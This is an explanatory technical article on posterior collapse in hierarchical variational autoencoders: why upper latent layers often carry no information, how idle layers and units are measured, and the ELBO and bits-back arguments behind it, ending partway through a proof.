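# Posterior collapse and unused upper layers in hierarchical variational autoencoders

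## What is a hierarchical VAE, and what does it mean for a layer to go unused?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network model that generates data, such as images or sentences, from unobserved random numbers. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced it in 2013. A hierarchical VAE arranges these random numbers in layers, and each layer helps determine the one below it. Researchers stacked the layers hoping the upper ones would encode abstract facts about the data, such as which object a picture shows. In practice, the upper layers often contain no information about the data after training, a failure usually called posterior collapse.

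### A VAE with one layer

In a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, each image x is a list of pixel values that depend on one another, since ink at one point of a stroke makes ink at the next point likely. A VAE accounts for such patterns with a latent variable z, an unobserved random quantity from which the model generates the image. Usually z is a list of perhaps 50 numbers, each called a unit. To make an image, the model draws z from a distribution called the prior, p(z), normally a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every unit. A network called the decoder then maps z to a distribution over images, p(x|z), for instance a probability of ink at each pixel.

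Training also requires working backwards from a real image x to the values of z that could have produced it. The true posterior p(z|x) gives the exact answer, but computing it would mean adding up the contributions of every possible z. A second network, the encoder, estimates it instead by taking in x and outputting a mean and a variance for each unit, which together define the approximate posterior q(z|x).

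Both networks train on a single objective, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, write it as

ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E stands for the average over values of z drawn from q(z|x). The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder gives the original image a high probability after starting from the encoder's z. The KL divergence on the right measures how far the approximate posterior lies from the prior. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The ELBO never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability of the image under the model, and the gap between them is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one.

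For a single unit with posterior mean μ and variance σ², and the standard Gaussian as prior, the divergence has a closed form, which Shirvani (2026) gives in *Image Generation Models*, a survey of the field:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

Suppose that for one image of a 7 the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL divergence is ½ (1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1), or about 0.82 nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The shifted mean contributes 0.5 nats and the narrower distribution contributes the other 0.32. If the encoder outputs a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 instead, the divergence is zero. If it does so for every image in the dataset, a draw of this unit gives no information about which image went in.

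That link between KL divergence and information holds in general. Lai and colleagues show that the KL term, averaged over the dataset, is the sum of two non-negative parts. One is the mutual information between x and z, which is how much knowing z reveals about x. The other is the divergence from the aggregate posterior, which is q(z|x) averaged over the data, to the prior. If the averaged KL term is zero, both parts are zero, so z carries no information about the data. A positive KL term can overstate how much information z carries, because some of it may come from a mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior.

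### Stacking the layers

In a hierarchical VAE the single z gives way to L groups of latent variables, or stochastic layers. Here z1 is the layer nearest the data and zL is the top layer, though some papers number them the other way. Generation starts at the top. The model draws zL from a fixed prior, then draws each lower layer in turn, and finally draws the image. In the simplest version each layer depends only on the layer directly above it:

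p(x, z1, …, zL) = p(x|z1) p(z1|z2) … p(zL).

This is a Markov hierarchy. Each factor in the middle is typically a Gaussian, with a mean and variance that a network computes from the layer above, so a lower layer's prior changes with each sample from the layer above it. The image depends directly only on z1, so anything zL contributes has to pass through every layer in between.

Zhao, Song and Ermon (2017), in *Learning Hierarchical Features from Generative Models*, set this beside a more general form in which each layer depends on all the layers above it, and the image depends on all of them. With three layers it reads

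p(x, z1, z2, z3) = p(x|z1, z2, z3) p(z1|z2, z3) p(z2|z3) p(z3).

The general form places no restriction on the joint distribution, since any joint distribution factorises this way. It also covers later designs in which upper layers connect directly to the data. *Generative Models* (2026) still distinguishes between general and Markov hierarchies in the same way.

One reason to stack latent layers is that a stack can represent more complicated distributions than a single Gaussian layer can, with little extra computation. Sønderby, Raiko and colleagues (2016) point out in *Ladder Variational Autoencoders* that a hierarchy allows strong correlations among the units of the lower layers, even though each layer, given the layer above, is a simple Gaussian with independent units.

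The other motive was abstraction, an idea taken from image classifiers. In a deep classifier, the early layers tend to respond to edges and basic shapes and the later ones to whole objects. Zhao and colleagues describe the hope that a generative model would learn a similar hierarchy of features. They write that if the top layer, zL, held the class of an object, the layer below could hold the distribution of its parts given that class. In a three-layer model of a photograph of a spaniel on a lawn, z3 would ideally hold the fact that this is a spaniel on grass, z2 the dog's pose, and z1 the texture of the coat and grass. Resampling z1 and z2 while keeping z3 fixed would then produce other spaniels on other lawns. Resampling only z1 would keep the same dog in the same pose but change the curl of its fur.

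This expectation has lasted. Maaløe, Fraccaro and colleagues (2019) based the method for spotting anomalous images in *BIVA* on the hypothesis that the higher layers of their model hold high-level meaning. Course notes such as *MCMC* (2025) still introduce hierarchical VAEs with abstract features at the top and detail at the bottom. One published result closely resembles the spaniel picture. *Hierarchical Adversarially Learned Inference* (2018) reports a two-layer model of celebrity faces in which changing entries of z2 altered traits such as gender, while changing z1 altered colour saturation or lip colour. However, the examples were selected and judged by eye, and the model was trained by competing against a second network, not by maximising the ELBO. The result is some evidence that two stochastic layers can separate high-level traits from detail, but not that VAE training leads them to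 do so.

### The encoder and the cost of each layer

A stack of latent layers needs an encoder for all of them. The early choice was bottom-up inference, in which the encoder samples z1 from the image, then z2 from z1, and so on upwards:

q(z1, …, zL|x) = q(z1|x) q(z2|z1) … q(zL|zL−1),

where zL−1 is the layer just below the top. (Ladder inference, a later design, samples from the top layer down.)

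Because the model and the encoder both factorise into one piece per layer, the ELBO does too. The logarithm turns the products into sums, and the terms pair off by layer. Lai and colleagues write the result as a reconstruction term minus one KL term for each layer, which for three layers means:

- for z1, the divergence from q(z1|x) to p(z1|z2);
- for z2, the divergence from q(z2|z1) to p(z2|z3);
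- for z3, the divergence from q(z3|z2) to the fixed prior p(z3).

With a bottom-up encoder, only the top layer's term is strictly a KL divergence. A KL divergence between q(z1|x) and p(z1|z2) would hold z2 fixed while averaging over z1, but the encoder draws z2 from z1, so z2 varies with z1. The exact term for z1 is the average of log q(z1|x) − log p(z1|z2) over joint draws of both layers, and it can be negative.

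For any encoder, the total KL term can be split into genuine KL divergences by working from the top layer down. The top layer contributes the divergence from q(zL|x) to p(zL). Each lower layer contributes the average divergence from its approximate posterior, given the image and all the layers above, to its prior, given the layers above. Each term is zero or more and measures what a layer adds to the layers above it. Kuzina and Tomczak (2023) use this form in *Discouraging Posterior Collapse in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders Using Context* because their encoder already samples in that order.

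### When a layer has collapsed

Kuzina and Tomczak define posterior collapse for a single layer zk by the equation

p(zk | layers above, x) = p(zk | layers above).

Once the layers above zk are known, the image gives no further information about zk. The top layer, zL, has nothing above it, so the condition becomes p(zL|x) = p(zL).

A collapsed lower layer can still vary from image to image, because its prior depends on the layers above it. Suppose the earlier unit, with a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, is in z1. If the layer above has already set the unit's prior to the same mean and standard deviation, the KL divergence is zero, although the same posterior had a divergence of 0.82 nats from a standard Gaussian. For another image, both distributions might shift to a mean of −2, and the divergence would still be zero. The collapsed layer varies, but it adds no information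 beyond what z2 and the layers above it have already fixed. A collapsed top layer has the same distribution for every image, because there is no layer above it to change its prior.

The equation concerns the true posterior, which nobody can compute, so in practice researchers look at the encoder's approximation. Kuzina and Tomczak explain that if a layer's true posterior has collapsed, its approximate posterior also collapses when the ELBO is at its maximum, but the reverse does not always hold. An encoder restricted to too simple a family of distributions may output the prior for a layer whose true posterior depends on the image. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) argues for the name "latent variable collapse" instead of "posterior collapse", because what disappears is any knowledge of where an input lies in latent space.

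Papers use "collapse" to describe the failure of a single unit, a whole layer, or a whole model whose output no longer depends on any latent variable. The earliest reports of collapse in VAEs, from 2015 and 2016, include a clear case of each.

Researchers studied unused units before unused layers. In *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (September 2015), Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov trained two-layer models on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on characters from many alphabets (Omniglot), with 100 units in z1 and 50 in z2. They counted a unit as active if its posterior mean varied enough from image to image. Between 16 and 44 units in z1 were active, but only 4 to 7 in z2. Removing the inactive units changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats, which confirmed that they were idle. The z2 layer had not collapsed, however, because a few of its units still carried information. On MNIST,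 the standard two-layer VAE also beat the one-layer version, with a negative log-likelihood of 85.33 nats per image against 86.76 (lower is better). It is unclear how much of that gain came from the five active units in z2, since the two-layer network was also larger in other ways.

In November 2015, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues reported the whole-model case in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Their VAE had one latent vector per sentence and a decoder that predicted each word from the words before it. In nearly all of their straightforward training runs, q(z|x) became equal to the prior, so the KL term went to zero. The result was an ordinary language model, which could still write sentences, but changing z had no effect on them. This model had one stochastic layer; in a hierarchical VAE, the equivalent would be the collapse of every layer at once.

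Sønderby and colleagues reported the collapse of entire upper layers in 2016. Their largest models had five stochastic layers, with 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units from bottom to top. In the plain version with bottom-up inference, trained on MNIST, every layer above z2 had collapsed completely onto a standard Gaussian. The two lowest layers still carried information about the digits, so the total KL term could not show that the other three were unused. On Omniglot, going from one layer to five improved the plain model's test log-likelihood only slightly, from −111.21 to −110.46, which suggested that the upper layers were contributing little.

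Sønderby and colleagues trace inactive units to a 2001 note by David MacKay on variational methods, long before VAEs existed. Stacked latent variables are as old as the VAE, but Andersson, Wahlström and Schön (2021) note in *Learning deep autoregressive models for hierarchical data* that the first stacks improved only slightly on a single layer. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) lists weak use of the higher-level latents among the known faults of bottom-up inference.

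## How is an unused layer detected, and how much of a deep hierarchy is idle?

Researchers measure each layer or unit separately because the total KL term can hide idle layers. These measures sometimes give conflicting results. In small networks from 2023, most units were idle and the top few layers held almost no information about the image. Most units are also idle in larger networks, but there is some evidence that these networks use their top layers.

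### KL divergence for each unit and layer

For unit i of layer k, Kuzina and Tomczak compute

KL(k, i) = E[ KL( q(zk,i | layers above, x) ‖ p(zk,i | layers above) ) ],

where the average E runs over test images x and over the encoder's draws of the layers above. The sum over a layer's units is that layer's KL.

*Very Deep VAEs Generalize Autoregressive Models and Can Outperform Them on Images* (Child, 2020) plotted the running total from the top layer downwards for several networks with 73 stochastic layers, trained on ImageNet-32, a set of photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. Idle layers appear as a flat stretch on this plot. The total stayed at zero through the top 45 layers in one network and the top 13 in another, and began to rise immediately in a third. The networks differed in how they passed information between layers and enlarged the coarse ones, and the third also had the lowest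 loss.

A layer's KL measures how much information the layer carries, but not what kind. *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* (2023), a paper on setting each layer's KL separately, points out that information theory separates relevant from redundant information only by quantity. Ten nats about the texture of a lawn count the same as ten nats about the dog standing on it. Averages over units can also mislead, because adding idle units lowers the mean without changing what the other units do.

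### Active units

Burda and colleagues used a simpler statistic. For a unit u it is

A(u) = Var over x of E[u | x],

the variance, from image to image, of the unit's posterior mean. They called a unit active if A(u) was above 0.01. The exact threshold mattered little, because in every model they examined the values fell into two widely separated groups. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes a similar split in the posterior's spread: training pushes units with little signal towards the prior's standard deviation of 1 and leaves the others active.

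Because A(u) uses only the posterior mean, it can miss a unit that carries information in its variance. Suppose a top-layer unit has a posterior mean of 0 for every image, but a standard deviation of 1 for half of them and 0.1 for the rest. Its average KL divergence is about 0.9 nats, but A(u) is zero.

In a hierarchy, the opposite error, counting a collapsed unit as active, is more serious because a collapsed unit in a lower layer can still vary with the layers above it. Suppose a unit in z2 has a posterior mean close to +1 for images of a 7 and −1 for images of a 1, with equal numbers of each, and the prior and posterior of a unit in z1 both follow it in the same way. The unit in z1 has a KL divergence of zero, but its A(u) is about 1, a hundred times the threshold, so a count of active units would include it.

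This error cannot occur in the top layer, because its prior is fixed. The KL divergence formula for a Gaussian unit implies that an active unit in that layer has an average KL of at least half of A(u), or 0.005 nats at the threshold. In lower layers, a unit that the decoder relies on can also count as inactive if its learned prior is narrow. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.05, for example, the posterior mean could move by that much between images and give a variance of only 0.0025, which is below the threshold.

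### Collapse on most inputs

An average over images cannot distinguish a unit with a KL of 0.1 nats on every image from one with 2 nats on one image in twenty and zero on the rest. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, use a definition from 2019 that looks at the images one by one. A unit is (ε, δ)-collapsed if

P over x [ KL( q(zi|x) ‖ p(zi) ) < ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

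With δ at 0.05, as in their experiments, a unit counts as collapsed if its KL is below ε on at least 95% of images. They plot the number of collapsed units against ε. In a linear VAE with five units, three of them superfluous by design, three collapsed at an ε of only 0.00008. For a lower layer, p(zi) must be the prior given the layers above, or the measure has the same flaw as counting active units.

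A drawback of the definition is that it counts a unit as collapsed if the unit responds strongly to a rare feature and to nothing else. *S2WTM* (2025), a paper on topic models for text, uses a stricter definition that requires the divergence to be below ε for every input.

Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, argue against using a single ε. Some images need much more latent information than others, so they think one tolerance is too lax for complicated images and too strict for simple ones. They propose a tolerance ε(x) that depends on the input. However, their formal definition makes ε(x) constant across the dataset and lets it decrease only at points outside it. They also leave the function unspecified, and their experiments use active units, KL and an estimate of mutual information instead.

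Those experiments suggest caution in interpreting active units. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, a plain one-layer VAE had 13% active units and an estimated mutual information of 3.84. Adding a loss term and lowering the KL weight raised the share of active units to 95%, but the estimate only to 3.86. Either the new units mostly repeated information in the old ones, or the estimate had reached its ceiling. The second seems likely, because on three of the four datasets every model scored between 3.7 and 4.0.

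### Reconstruction from the top layers

Another approach is to measure how much of an image the upper layers determine. Kuzina and Tomczak encode a test image and keep the encoder's samples for the top m layers. They draw the other L − m layers from the model's prior, given the layers above, and decode the result. They then compare the output with the original using MS-SSIM, which measures structural similarity at several scales and equals 1 for identical images. If the top m layers are idle, the encoder's samples for them are no different from draws from the prior, so the output is a random image unrelated to the original.

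A poor score does not prove that the layers are idle. If a top layer encoded only that the photograph shows a spaniel on grass, the model would generate a different spaniel on a different lawn, which might match the original poorly. The scores also need a baseline, because unrelated images can share some structure.

*Diverse super-resolution with pretrained deep hiererarchical VAEs* (2022) describes a test that uses neither an original image nor the encoder. It draws 50 full sets of latents from the prior. For each set, it fixes the top k groups, resamples everything below them five times, shrinks the five resulting images and measures how much they differ pixel by pixel. If they barely differ, the top k groups determine the coarse layout. The test therefore measures how much the generative model depends on its upper layers, but not how well the encoder puts information into them.

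### When only the encoder has collapsed

KL, active units and (ε, δ)-collapse all examine the approximate posterior, which can collapse when the true one has not. Kuzina and Tomczak work out how far apart the two then are. If q(z|x) equals the prior p(z), the divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one is

log p(x) − E[log p(x|z)],

with the average taken over z from the prior. This gap is zero only if the decoder gives the image the same probability for practically every z, which means that the decoder ignores z.

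The gap is not zero in a simple example. Let z be a fair coin instead of a Gaussian, and let the decoder give a certain image a probability of 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails. The posterior probability of heads given that image is 0.8. If the encoder outputs 0.5 instead, its KL divergence from the prior is zero, so the unit has collapsed by every encoder-based measure, even though the decoder still uses the coin. The gap is log 0.5 − ½ (log 0.8 + log 0.2), or 0.22 nats.

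Collapse of the approximate posterior therefore implies collapse of the true posterior only if the decoder's output no longer depends on the latent. Kuzina and Tomczak assume that their encoder is flexible enough for its collapse to indicate that the true posterior has collapsed too. A direct check is to remove the idle units and see whether the likelihood changes. It hardly changed in the one- and two-layer models of Burda and colleagues, so the decoder was not using those units.

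### Small hierarchies

Before 2023, many researchers believed that ladder inference, which samples from the top layer down, had largely solved posterior collapse. Kuzina and Tomczak tested this on MNIST with four ladder networks of increasing depth, keeping the number of parameters roughly constant.

| Layers | Parameters | Latent units | Active units | Mean KL per unit (nats) | Negative log-likelihood (nats) |
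|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 676,000 | 490 | 38.3% | 0.047 | 79.6 |
| 6 | 624,000 | 735 | 37.9% | 0.031 | 78.8 |
| 8 | 657,000 | 980 | 33.5% | 0.022 | 78.3 |
| 10 | 651,000 | 1,225 | 33.6% | 0.018 | 77.9 |

Close to 60% of the units had almost no KL divergence, which is strong evidence that ladder inference does not use every unit. The downward trends in the table are weaker evidence, because although the share of active units fell, their number rose from about 188 to about 412. Multiplying the mean KL by the number of units gives a total of 22 or 23 nats for every network, so the deeper ones spread the same total over more units. The negative log-likelihood also improved by 1.7 nats, but layers and units increased together, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

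These percentages also do not show that the upper layers were the idle ones. The eight-layer design has 196 units in its four upper layers, each a 7 × 7 grid, and 784 in the four lower layers nearest the data, each a 14 × 14 grid. In their later comparison, the baseline of this size had 336 active units and 644 idle ones. Even if every unit in the upper layers was idle, at least 448 of the idle units were in the lower layers.

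On Omniglot, a network of the same shape had 50.4% active units. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a 29-layer network had about 7,500 active units out of 105,000, or 7.1%. The CIFAR-10 network had a much smaller share of active units than the MNIST one but a higher mean KL per unit, at 0.048 nats against 0.023. Apparently, either a small share of its units carried a great deal of information, or many informative units varied too little to pass the threshold of 0.01.

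Kuzina and Tomczak also ran the reconstruction test on the CIFAR-10 network. The encoder's samples from about the top five layers carried little or no information about the image. Between the fifth and tenth layers from the top, the similarity score rose from 0.6 to 0.8, and the reconstructions became reasonable. This is the clearest evidence in their study that whole upper layers were nearly empty. But based on the layer sizes the study lists, those top five layers hold only 904 units, under 1% of the total, so they explain almost none of the 93% that were idle.

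The network was also weak for its kind, scoring 3.28 bits per dimension, a measure of negative log-likelihood per colour value on which lower is better. Child's 45-layer network, with nearly twice as many parameters, had scored 2.87 on the same data. Kuzina and Tomczak say they lacked the computing power to train a network that large.

### Larger hierarchies

Hazami, Mama and Thurairatnam (2022), in *Efficient-VDVAE*, measured idle units in a much larger network trained on 256 × 256 photographs of faces. They ranked units by average KL and replaced the posteriors of the lowest-ranked units with the prior. The negative ELBO was 2.17 bits per dimension both with all posteriors kept and with only 5% kept. It rose to 2.20 with 3% kept and to 2.43 with 2.5%. They concluded that about 3% of the latent space holds most of the information and that the rest can be removed without visible effect.

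The loss at 3% is only 0.03 bits per dimension, but a face at this resolution has 196,608 colour values, so the total is roughly 6,000 bits per image. Because the likelihood score is averaged over so many values, it is a poor test of the top layers. If a top layer held 100 bits about the pose and identity of a face, losing all of them would change the score by only 0.0005 bits per dimension.

Much of the idle share comes from the model's design. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024), a thesis that uses hierarchical VAEs to model vision, notes that convolutional networks arrange their latents in grids, which makes the latent space far larger than the image. In the study by Hazami and colleagues, the latents for the face dataset took up 4,433 gigabytes and the uncompressed pixels about 50. With so many more latents than pixels, a large idle share is expected,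 and it is weak evidence about whether the hierarchy works.

The direct evidence on the top layers of large networks is more favourable but less precise. Hazami and colleagues report seeing no idle coarse upper layers in the same experiments that found 97% of units dispensable. Child ran a version of the reconstruction test on faces, keeping the encoder's samples down to a given resolution and drawing the rest from the prior with reduced randomness. The first several layers held less than 1% of the latents but almost entirely determined the global features of the face.

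That is about the same share of the latents as in the five nearly empty layers of the CIFAR-10 network. The two results may differ because of the size of the network, the data or the training. The tests also differed, since Child judged the faces by eye, and reduced randomness makes the samples look more alike. Faces that are all centred and facing forward may also be easier to summarise in a few numbers than CIFAR-10's mixture of animals and vehicles.

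Work from 2025 and 2026 has done more to define unused layers than to count them. Song and colleagues trained a large pretrained face network for a further 50,000 steps, with and without their added loss, and then put noise into the latents. The network trained without the loss produced nearly the same face each time, and the one trained with it produced more varied faces, but they compared the faces visually and did not count idle layers. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* argues from the theory of linear factor models that collapse becomes more probable with each higher layer. Plots like Child's could test this. They show that the outcome also depends on the architecture, since networks of the same depth had anywhere from 45 empty layers at the top to none.

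## Why does the training objective give the upper layers so little to do?

In a Markov hierarchy, the decoder computes the image from z1 alone, so the upper layers can improve the ELBO only by giving z1 a better prior. If one Gaussian layer and a flexible decoder can already model the data, the ELBO is the same whether or not the upper layers carry information. With an imperfect encoder, the ELBO is usually higher when the upper layers are empty.

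### Upper layers as a prior for z1

Averaging over the upper layers turns a Markov hierarchy into a VAE with one layer. With two layers,

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z1) p(z1) dz1, where p(z1) = ∫ p(z1|z2) p(z2) dz2.

The upper layer z2 affects the distribution of images only through the shape of p(z1), which a hierarchy learns instead of fixing it as a standard Gaussian, as an ordinary VAE does. The effect of z2 is also indirect in the ladder VAE of 2016, because the model's likelihood depends directly only on z1, as *Hierarchical VAE with a Diffusion-based VampPrior* (2024) points out.

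Tomczak and Welling (2017), in *VAE with a VampPrior*, worked out which prior is best. They split the ELBO, averaged over the dataset, into a reconstruction term, the entropy of the approximate posterior, and the average log-probability of the encoder's samples under the prior. Only the last term contains the prior, and it is highest when the prior equals the aggregate posterior, q(z1). If the encoder and decoder for z1 stay fixed, replacing a standard Gaussian prior with this ideal one raises the ELBO by

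KL(q(z1) ‖ N(0, 1)),

which is therefore the most that the upper layers can add. If q(z1) is already a standard Gaussian, they can add nothing. If its units are independent Gaussians with other means and variances, the prior of z1 can match them with constants and still does not need z2. The upper layers have work to do only if q(z1) has some further structure, such as clusters or correlations between units.

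Suppose z1 is a single unit and the dataset contains equal numbers of 1s and 7s. The encoder places the 1s around −0.98 and the 7s around +0.98, each group with a standard deviation of 0.2. The overall distribution q(z1) has mean 0 and variance 1, like the standard Gaussian, but has two separate peaks. Its divergence from the standard Gaussian is −ln 0.2 − ln 2, or 0.92 nats. A z2 that indicates which digit the image shows would recover all 0.92 nats, and would itself carry ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information about the image.

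Training can also remove the clusters instead of modelling them. The encoder could spread the 1s over the negative half of a standard Gaussian and the 7s over the positive half, and the decoder could learn to draw a different digit on each side of zero. q(z1) would then be Gaussian, and z2 would be unnecessary. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) contrasts these two ways of lowering a KL term. One moves the prior towards the posteriors, which is impossible if the prior is fixed, and the other pulls the posteriors towards a common distribution. A hierarchical VAE can do either.

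Tomczak and Welling's results suggest roughly how much a better prior helps. Their VampPrior approximates the aggregate posterior by averaging the encoder's outputs for a few hundred artificial inputs, which are learned during training. On a version of MNIST whose pixels are randomly turned black or white, a one-layer VAE had a test log-likelihood of −84.50 nats with a standard Gaussian prior and −82.38 with the VampPrior. A two-layer VAE with a standard Gaussian at the top reached −82.42. The second layer thus added about 2 nats, almost exactly as much as the better prior, as we would expect if a second layer is mainly a learned prior. However, the two-layer decoder also received z2 directly, which may have contributed to the gain. Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026), in *VampPrior Unleashed*, gained up to 3.6 nats more on MNIST by letting the widths of the prior's components differ from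 those of the encoder's outputs, so the original VampPrior had not achieved all the improvement possible from a better prior.

### How much information can reach the top

In a Markov hierarchy, z2 affects x only through z1. A standard result of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

I(x; zL) ≤ … ≤ I(x; z2) ≤ I(x; z1),

where I is mutual information. No layer can carry more information about the image than the layer below it. Dieng, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Avoiding Latent Variable Collapse with Generative Skip Models*, apply the same inequality to the deterministic layers inside a decoder.

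The chain of inequalities holds for the generative model and also for the samples of a bottom-up encoder, which computes z2 from z1 without using the image again. Tomczak and Welling suggest that deeper layers may become inactive for this reason, since less information from the data reaches them and the KL term more easily pulls them to the prior. A ladder encoder uses evidence from the image at every layer, so its samples need not satisfy the inequalities except at the optimum, where the encoder and model match.

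The inequality sets only an upper limit on the information in z2. A z2 that copied z1 exactly would carry as much information as z1, so the inequality alone cannot explain an empty layer.

### A two-layer example

A model with one unit per layer is simple enough to solve exactly:

- z2 ~ N(0, 1)
- z1 given z2 ~ N(w z2, 1 − w²)
- x given z1 ~ N(z1, 0.25)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly z1 depends on z2. At w = 0 the top layer has no effect on anything below it.

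The variance of z1 is w² + (1 − w²) = 1 for every w. So z1 is always a standard Gaussian, and x is always Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.25. If the data have that distribution too, every value of w fits them perfectly and gives the same log-likelihood.

With exact inference, the total KL term, averaged over the data, is the mutual information between x and both latents. Once z1 is known, z2 adds nothing about x, so this equals I(x; z1). The variance of x is 1.25, and it falls to 0.25 when z1 is known, which gives

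total KL = ½ ln(1.25 / 0.25) = 0.805 nats.

To find the top layer's share, note that x has variance 1.25 − w² when only z2 is known. The KL terms of the two layers are therefore

- for z2: ½ ln(1.25 / (1.25 − w²));
- for z1 given z2: ½ ln((1.25 − w²) / 0.25).

The terms for the top layer and z1 always sum to 0.805 nats. At w = 0.9, the top layer carries 0.522 nats and z1 adds 0.283. At w = 0, the top layer carries nothing and z1 carries all 0.805. *Trading Information between Latents in Hierarchical Variational Autoencoders* calls such terms layer-wise rates.

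The ELBO penalises the total amount of information, regardless of which layer carries it. Because the reconstruction term contains only z1, information in z2 can offset its own KL only by lowering the KL of z1. At w = 0.9, z2 adds 0.522 nats of KL and lowers the KL of z1 by exactly the same amount, so an active top layer and an empty one have the same ELBO.

Now suppose the encoder treats z1 and z2 as independent once x is given, so that q(z1, z2|x) = q(z1|x) q(z2|x). At w = 0.9 the true posterior does not have this form. Given x, z1 has variance 0.2, z2 has variance 0.352, and their covariance is 0.18. The squared correlation is

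ρ² = 0.18² / (0.2 × 0.352) = 0.46.

For two correlated Gaussian variables, the closest encoder that treats them as independent has a KL divergence of −½ ln(1 − ρ²) from the true posterior, here 0.308 nats. The ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by this amount. The encoder's distributions become too narrow, which improves the reconstruction term by 0.184 nats but raises the total KL term from 0.805 to 1.297 nats.

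At w = 0 the true posterior has no correlation, the encoder is exact, and there is no loss. This is the highest ELBO any model could reach on these data. Other values of w fall in between:

| w | KL of z2, exact inference | KL of z1 given z2, exact inference | ELBO lost if the encoder treats them as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.805 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.693 | 0.032 |
| 0.9 | 0.522 | 0.283 | 0.308 |
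| 0.99 | 0.766 | 0.038 | 1.192 |

Training now favours an empty top layer, although the data have not changed and the model fits them equally well at every w. The lower layer stays in use throughout because the decoder's variance of 0.25 is well below the data's variance of 1.25. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that collapse begins when the decoder's variance reaches the data's variance.

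The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because its encoder treats the layers as independent. A bottom-up encoder would be exact here, since the true posterior of z2 given z1 is N(w z1, 1 − w²), and so would a ladder encoder. The loss comes from a dependence between layers that the encoder cannot represent, not from the direction in which it samples. In networks with nonlinear layers, the true posteriors are generally not Gaussian, so an encoder with Gaussian outputs usually cannot match them exactly in either direction.

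As more layers are added, the higher ones carry less information about x. If every link between layers has w = 0.9, exact inference gives 0.372 nats about x in z3, 0.277 in z4 and 0.211 in z5. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* attributes the growing risk of collapse in higher layers to a similar effect, the upward spread of indeterminacy, which is the uncertainty about a latent that remains once the data are known. But at w = 0.9 the information in z5 is still well above zero, so this decrease alone does not produce the complete collapse that Sønderby and colleagues found above z2.

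### The bits-back argument

*Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (Chen, Kingma and colleagues, 2016) explains the preference for an empty latent by treating a VAE as a method of compression. To transmit an image, a sender first sends a value of z, using a code based on the prior, and then the pixels, using a code based on p(x|z). Several values of z may suit the same image, and the sender can use the choice among them to carry part of a second message. After decoding the image, the receiver runs the same encoder on it and recovers that part. The net code length for the image is the number of bits sent minus the number recovered.

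Suppose z has eight equally likely values, so sending one takes 3 bits, and four of them fit the image equally well. The encoder's choice among those four carries 2 bits of the second message, so z adds a net 1 bit to the total length. If the encoder only ever chooses between two of the four, its choice carries 1 bit of the second message, and z adds a net 2 bits. The extra bit is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one.

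In general, the expected net length of the code is the negative ELBO:

E[−log p(x)] + E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))].

The first term can never be lower than the entropy of the data. If a decoder is powerful enough to reach that limit without using z, the true posterior equals the prior. The encoder can then match it exactly by outputting the prior for every image, which makes the second term zero. A model that uses z cannot make the first term smaller, and its second term is positive whenever its encoder is inexact, as with the 0.308 nats in the two-layer example. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decoder will model whatever it can without z, and that z will contain only the remainder.

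Their main case was a decoder that predicts each word or pixel from the earlier ones, like the sentence model of Bowman and colleagues. The reasoning extends to a hierarchy if we treat everything below z2, including z1, as the decoder for z2. This decoder is a complete one-layer VAE, and if it can model the data without z2, z2 doesn't need to carry any information.

The argument has two limits. First, it requires inexact inference; with exact inference, the second term is zero whether or not the model uses z. Chen and colleagues expected this term to remain significant in most practical models, because no method had made approximate posteriors match the true ones exactly. Second, the preference holds only if training optimises the ELBO well, so they did not offer the argument as a replacement for KL annealing or free bits, and used such methods in their own experiments.

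The same preference can also put useful information into a latent variable. Chen and colleagues propose a decoder that predicts each pixel from only a small window of its neighbours. In the photograph of the spaniel, such a decoder could model the texture of the grass but would need z for the outline of the dog. Similarly, a hierarchy could move the outline into its upper layers if its lower layers could model only local detail. However, a z1 that covers the whole image and feeds a flexible decoder is not limited to local detail.

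### Can z1 alone reproduce the data?

Zhao and colleagues make a stronger claim about Markov hierarchies. Their Proposition 1 concerns a model that has reached the global maximum of the ELBO. Starting from any image x, repeat two steps:

1. draw z1 from the encoder, q(z1|x);
2. draw a new x from the decoder, p(x|z1).

This is a Gibbs chain, a procedure that samples from a joint distribution by updating one variable at a time. According to the proposition, the chain's images eventually follow the data distribution if the chain is ergodic, meaning that it can reach every part of the distribution from any starting point. The chain never uses z2 or anything above it.

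The proof starts by writing the average ELBO as

−H(data) − KL(data ‖ p(x)) − E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))],

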